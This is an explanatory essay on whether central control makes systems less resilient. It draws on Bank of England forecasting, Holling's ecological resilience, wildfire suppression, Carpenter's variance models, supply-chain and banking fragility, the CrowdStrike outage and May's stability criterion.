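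A central bank's forecast is also hard to judge. If the Bank forecasts 4% inflation, raises rates and gets 2%, the forecast was wrong even though the policy worked. As Taylor stresses in *Central reservations*, the Bank's forecasts are conditional. They assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, and Coroneo notes that markets have often been wrong about that path. Other conventions have also caused errors. In February 2021 the Bank left out an extension of the government's furlough scheme that nearly everyone expected, and so forecast too much unemployment.

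Bernanke judged large errors in those years "probably inevitable", but he criticised the Bank's tools. Staff had to move figures between models by hand, and they built each forecast by adjusting the last one, which can hide a change in how the economy works. He recommended that they study their forecast errors systematically and publish scenarios of what the Bank would do if events turned out differently. Studying the errors adds a slower feedback loop, in which the Bank corrects its model as well as its interest rate. The Bank published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026. Central Banking's *BoE's new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors* lists energy and global export prices as reasons for the missed surge, and says the Bank then underestimated how far wages would follow prices.

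In its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026), the Bank of England expected inflation to be back near 2% from April. Another shock came when war broke out in Iran later in February. By November the Bank was forecasting that inflation would peak at 4.9%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. It then raised its rate to 4%, a little more than eight months after the war began. Pittaway (2026), in *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*, points out that traders immediately began to expect higher rates, which pushed up the cost of new mortgages by about a percentage point while the Bank kept its own rate unchanged. Expecting a rate rise therefore had some of the effect of an actual one. But most existing borrowers have fixed-rate mortgages and will pay more only when those end, so much of the effect is still to come.

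## Whether control reduces resilience

British inflation took 19 months to fall from its 2022 peak to the Bank of England's 2% target. This shows how quickly the system recovered, but not how large a shock would have broken it. A record of steadiness is therefore weak evidence against the claim that control reduces the size of shock a system can withstand.

### Two meanings of resilience

The ecologist Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, complained that his colleagues cared too much about whether populations stayed constant and too little about whether they survived. He thought that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch might make the fish more likely to die out.

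Holling later named the two properties. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996), engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance and how quickly it returns to its steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. After a small push, a marble in a narrow cup rolls back to the middle much faster than one in a wide, shallow bowl, but a push of three centimetres may knock the marble out of the cup.

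Catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish in the Great Lakes stayed high for a long time under heavy fishing, then suddenly collapsed. The fish did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased. Anyone who had only the catch records would have thought the fisheries sound until shortly before the collapse. Ecological resilience is hard to measure because a system can look sound until shortly before it collapses, and the direct way to find its breaking point is to push it past that point.

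Resilience isn't always desirable. Dahlberg (2015), in *Resilience and Complexity*, points out that terrorist networks and organised crime can be extremely resilient. He also cites the political theorists Brad Evans and Julian Reid, who complain that governments use talk of resilience to persuade people to look after themselves.

### The pathology of command and control

In 1996 Holling and Meffe, in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, described what happens when an agency reduces the natural variation in a forest or fishery. They argued that the system becomes less able to absorb outside shocks, and that early success hides the damage. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, combined their account with James Scott's and with the anthropologist James Acheson's. The sequence is roughly as follows, with firefighting in the American West as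 the example:

1. An agency tries to hold one thing steady in a system it doesn't fully understand. After huge fires in the northern Rockies in 1910, the US Forest Service set out to suppress wildfire, and from 1935 it aimed to control each fire by 10 a.m. on the day after someone reported it.
2. The control works, and for decades much less forest burns.
3. People invest as though it will go on working. Between 1990 and 2010 the number of American homes in or beside wild vegetation grew from about 31 million to 43 million.
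4. The agency concentrates on efficiency and cuts back on research and monitoring.
5. The system loses the variety that protected it. Without regular small fires, dead wood and young trees fill the gaps between the old pines.
6. A shock that the system used to absorb destroys it. In a dry year, fire climbs through the young trees and kills whole stands.
7. People demand more control. Firefighting took 16% of the Forest Service's budget in 1995 and more than half in 2015.

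The fourth step fits this case badly, since the Forest Service opened a fire research laboratory in Montana in 1960. It fits the forests of New Brunswick in Canada better. From the 1950s the province sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers, and the pulp industry expanded. According to Holling, agency staff believed the damage was under control and wood was plentiful. But moderate infestation persisted over ever larger areas, and in the late 1970s a survey found too few trees to supply the existing mills, a shortage that a computer model had already predicted. The province then passed a new law that gave local companies more freedom within regional goals. Holling came to think that people could learn something useful from such crises.

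Cox doesn't conclude that less control is always better. Without any control, each user may take too much from a shared resource. He adds that private companies simplify nature too, and that small communities can also get stuck treating symptoms. Managing for a single goal can protect a whole system, as the US Endangered Species Act often does, because saving one species means saving its habitat.

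### What fire suppression did

The best long record comes from the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, where researchers have sampled more than 1,200 trees scarred by fires they survived. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reports 102 years with large fires between 1508 and 1899. The gap between them was usually three years and never more than twelve, but after 1899 there was no large fire for 78 years. Since 1995, fires have killed most or all of the trees on about 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape.

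To find out whether such fires could have happened before, they placed burned patches as large as the modern ones at random on a map of the scarred trees. Every arrangement would have destroyed sites that in fact survived for centuries, so fires this severe had not happened there in the previous 500 years. Shrubs and grass have replaced much of the lost forest, and few young conifers are growing back, so the burned land seems to have become a different kind of ecosystem.

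Control by a central agency is only part of the cause. The regular fires stopped around 1900, before the Forest Service existed. Wion and colleagues also blame livestock, which ate the grass that carried the flames, and the removal of Indigenous people who had burned the land deliberately. The ranchers weren't following anybody's plan. Firefighters later suppressed fires, and a warmer climate has made the ones they can't contain more severe.

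The effect of firefighting is hard to isolate because few landscapes have been free of it. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the level of suppression. Firefighters easily put out mild fires but fail against fierce ones, so the fires that remain are mostly fierce. The table compares maximum suppression with none.

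| Simulated result | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 |

In simulations, maximum suppression raised the average severity of a fire as much as 102 years of climate drying would. *The fire suppression bias* reports that, in practice, the Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the other 1% account for 98% of the burned area.

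Suppression can raise the share of fires that are fierce even as it reduces their number. Suppose there are 90 mild fires and 10 fierce ones, and crews put out 85 of the mild ones and 2 of the fierce ones. The fierce share rises from 10% to 62%, but only 8 fierce fires remain. Suppression also reduced the total area burned in the simulations. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong suppression cut it by up to about 89% in simulated Mediterranean landscapes. The evidence for lost resilience is therefore mainly the accumulated fuel, not the change in the mix of fires.

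*Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* cites studies that found more severe burning in recent decades in the southern Rockies but no significant rise in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. Some high mountain forests have always burned severely and grown back.

Kreider and colleagues also tested a policy of fighting fierce fires harder and letting more of the mild ones burn. The share of each fire that burned severely was then about 15% to 17% lower than with no firefighting. So the damage depends on which fires an agency controls, and a better plan might repair some of it.

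### Smoothing the short term

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tests the effect of smoothing out variation in computer models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. In the model, the water stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre arrives each year. Above 1.84 grams the lake turns murky and full of algae, and in between it alternates between the two states as its sediment stores and releases phosphorus.

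In the model, a sewage plant adjusts its discharge to offset the shocks of recent years. This reduces the swings in water quality that last less than about six years but increases the longer ones. The lake then leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it would without these adjustments.

For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, engineers call the exact form of this trade-off Bode's law. If a controller only reacts to past shocks, the logarithms of the variance at each speed of fluctuation, from slow to fast, add up to a fixed total. Suppose the variance is 1 at every speed and a manager cuts it to ¼ for the faster half of the fluctuations. It must then rise for the slower half, to 4 if the increase is spread evenly, because log ¼ + log 4 = 0. The average variance rises from 1 to 2.125. The law doesn't apply to a manager who can see a shock coming.

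Slow swings are dangerous to a lake because phosphorus accumulates, so ten bad years in a row can cause harm that ten scattered bad years wouldn't. In the fishery, smoothing the catch similarly made the fish collapse under lighter fishing, partly because it also raised the average catch slightly. On the cattle range, clearing woody plants to steady the supply of grass made the grass collapse with fewer cattle.

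Smoothing also removes information. A system's swings usually grow as it approaches a threshold, so a manager who suppresses them loses that warning. Carpenter and colleagues add that managers learn how an ecosystem works partly by watching it vary.

All three models contain thresholds because the researchers chose systems known to have them, so the results don't apply to every attempt to reduce variation. When the simulated rancher damped the slow swings instead and accepted larger fast ones, the grass stayed plentiful at every stocking level. This is also a form of control, although politicians and ranchers who have to plan a few years ahead may not like it.

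### Designed for the wrong shock

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle proposed a more general source of fragility, which they called highly optimised tolerance. In their model, a forester plants trees on a grid, leaving gaps as firebreaks. Sparks are more common in some places than in others, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands where they are rare.

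A row of 100 trees illustrates the problem. One spark falls each year. Nine times out of ten it lands among the first 10 trees, which are beside a road, and otherwise it lands at random among the remaining 90. The forester can cut three firebreaks. The best places are after the 5th, 10th and 55th trees, which leaves blocks of 5, 5, 45 and 45. The table compares this layout with four equal blocks of 25.

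| Where sparks land | Trees lost per year, tailored breaks | Trees lost per year, even breaks |
|---|---|---|
| As the forester expected | 9 | 25 |
| Anywhere, with equal chance | 41 | 25 |

The tailored layout is much better only while the road stays where it is. It is also more sensitive to mistakes, since if a tree grows in the third firebreak, one spark could burn 90 trees.

Carlson and Doyle thought that evolution, like engineering, produces such systems. Small communities may produce them too. Carpenter and colleagues mention the Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal, which became well tuned to familiar changes in weather and water but vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in local institutions. So this kind of fragility comes from fitting a system closely to past conditions, with or without a central planner. A central planner can fit a whole country to those conditions at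 once, which is a good reason to worry more about her mistakes, but she can also choose a design that is fitted less closely, such as evenly spaced firebreaks in a forest.

### Supply chains, banks and software

Many manufacturers keep very small stocks and have parts delivered just in time. In the spring of 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. Demand returned within months, but chipmakers had sold their capacity to electronics firms. The US Commerce Department later found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles that year.

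After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota, which invented just-in-time production, asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. It kept its factories running longer than most rivals, although it too cut output by about 40% in September 2021. Its headquarters had looked for the weak point in its supply chain and paid for a reserve. The link to central control is weak here, because competing firms each chose to hold low stocks to save money, without any authority telling them to.

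Governments can neglect reserves as well. The US federal government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. Finland's emergency supply agency, also part of central government, had kept stockpiling since the Cold War and still had masks to distribute.

In finance, the worry is that everybody holds the same assets. An essay in Rethink lists subprime mortgages among the schemes that seemed optimal but proved devastating, though it gives no data. The history of bank failures gives some reason to doubt that concentration makes banking fragile. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Canada had about ten banks, with branches across the country, and none failed in those years. These large banks could offset losses in a wheat province with business elsewhere, whereas many American banks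 were small and lent in one place. But the failure of one of Canada's ten would have done enormous damage.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike controlled the updates centrally, and sending this one to everyone at once was a serious mistake. But the airlines and hospitals had chosen the same product separately, for similar reasons, without any authority telling them to. Quick central updates also protect customers against new attacks. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines first.

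### A debate in *Environmental Research Letters*

Salliou and Stritih's *In complexity we trust* (2023) applied the argument about socialist planning to ecosystems, in response to government pledges such as the European Union's plan to plant 3 billion trees by 2030. Like Hayek, they doubted that a central authority could manage so many interactions. In their view, socialist planners and ecosystem managers had both simplified complex systems to make them predictable, and had made them more vulnerable.

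They recommended leaving decisions at the smallest workable scale and giving nature room to organise itself. In tropical forests, for example, natural regrowth has been more successful than planting. They accepted that intervention is sometimes necessary, such as when forest patches are too far apart for seeds to spread. They also accepted that markets are bad at providing public goods such as clean air.

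Critics replying in the same journal in 2024 feared that cynical politicians would use the argument to justify doing nothing. They also objected that decentralised decisions often produce uniform landscapes, a pattern they called "emergent simplicity". Owners with similar knowledge who face the same prices independently plant the same crop. The critics' examples include eucalyptus in Portugal, spruce in Germany, and maize and soya in the American Midwest.

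The best argument that control reduces resilience is that it can make a system uniform, so that one shock damages much of it. In 1970 at least three-quarters of American maize carried the same genetic trait, which saved seed companies the work of removing the male flowers by hand. A fungus that attacked plants with this trait destroyed about 15% of the crop. The uniformity arose because seed companies had each made the same sensible choice, without any ministry ordering it, and they switched back to other seed within a couple of years.

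Spruce is a worse example, because state foresters in Germany pioneered the single-species forest, and Scott opened his book with them. They later put up nest boxes for birds and brought in ants and spiders to try to replace what they had lost. Subsidies have also encouraged maize in the Midwest, so states and markets often simplify landscapes together.

The critics added that withdrawing the state can leave local people at the mercy of rich outsiders, and that some problems are too large for local decisions. For example, removing a dam helps the fish in one river but may increase global carbon emissions. They also denied that the Soviet Union's collapse had settled the theoretical debate about planning.

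Salliou and Stritih replied to their critics that they had never opposed all planning or wanted an unregulated market, and they agreed that climate change needs global coordination. But they defended their suspicion of large schemes, giving the example of tree planting in India, which had failed to increase forest cover. They also cited research from Brazil, Uganda and Guatemala in which clear property rights, including communal ones, helped to protect forests.

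By the end, the two sides mostly disagreed about which error to guard against. Neither counted how often central and local management succeed, so their exchange doesn't establish which is usually better. But the critics showed that removing the planner doesn't guarantee variety.

### May's criterion

They also questioned whether complexity protects a system at all, and cited the ecologist Robert May. In 1972 May imagined S species, each of which returns to its normal number at rate 1 if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C, and the effects are random, with an average of zero and a typical strength σ. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if

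σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Roughly, each species has SC neighbours pushing it up or down at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so together they amount to σ√(SC). If that exceeds each species' own tendency to recover, which is 1, some small disturbance will grow.

If a tenth of the possible links exist (C = 0.1), the system can tolerate an interaction strength σ of up to 0.32 with 100 species but only 0.16 with 400, so quadrupling the number of species halves the limit.

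Large ecosystems exist, so real networks must differ from May's random one. One difference is that predators and prey affect each other in opposite directions. More hares mean more lynx, which then reduce the number of hares. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang calculated that if every link is of this kind, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75, so 400 species could have a σ of 0.43. If the species in every linked pair either help or harm each other, the limit falls below 1. Real food webs also have many weak links and few strong ones, and their links are not arranged at random.

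May's formula covers only small disturbances near a steady state, so it measures only engineering resilience. Field evidence about larger shocks is mixed. The critics cited an experiment in which grassland with few species resisted drought better than grassland with many. Salliou and Stritih answered that the number of species is only one part of complexity, and that managers should preserve it as a precaution.

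The formula suggests that a planner can help by strengthening each part of a system. If each part corrects its own disturbances twice as fast, the links between parts can be twice as strong without making the system unstable. A regulator who makes every bank hold more capital strengthens each part in this way, without having to foresee which bank will get into trouble.

### Planning for uncertain shocks

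Planners also have methods for making decisions when they can't predict the future. With stochastic programming, they choose the action with the best average result over a list of possible futures, weighted by probability, and allow for what they could do later in each one. With robust optimisation, they ignore the probabilities and choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

Suppose a health ministry must prepare for a pandemic with a 10% chance of happening. It can stockpile masks for $1 each, buy them in the emergency for $20 each, or pay a factory $0.30 per mask to stand ready and another $3 per mask if it has to produce them.

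| Plan | Cost per mask, no pandemic | Cost per mask, pandemic | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in the emergency | $0 | $20 | $2.00 |
| Factory on standby | $0.30 | $3.30 | $0.60 |
| Stockpile | $1 | $1 | $1.00 |

The ministry would choose the standby factory using stochastic programming and the stockpile using robust optimisation. Even with stochastic programming, it doesn't need an accurate probability, because the factory has the lowest average cost for any probability between about 2% and 23%. This weakens the argument that planning is hopeless without good forecasts.

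Both methods protect the ministry only against shocks that someone has listed in advance. Masks do not help in a chip shortage, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that it is much easier to prepare for known shocks than for unimagined ones.

Holling found a possible model in warm-blooded animals, which he treated as a counterexample to his own theory. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, not far below the level that would kill them, yet they have flourished. He compared the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive, which were about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water, and 20 for warm-blooded animals. Tight control of body temperature did therefore go with less resilience to changes in it, although three broad groups of animals are slim evidence for his claim that control always has this effect. But warm-blooded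 animals can stay active in places that are too cold for others.

He thought warm-blooded animals could take the risk because they have five ways of regulating temperature, such as sweating and generating heat. None is very efficient, but they work over different and overlapping ranges, so one can take over where another fails. A planner could copy this by keeping several suppliers, some stock and a standby factory. This is expensive, and the animals' system also takes a lot of energy. They use about ten times as much as cold-blooded animals.
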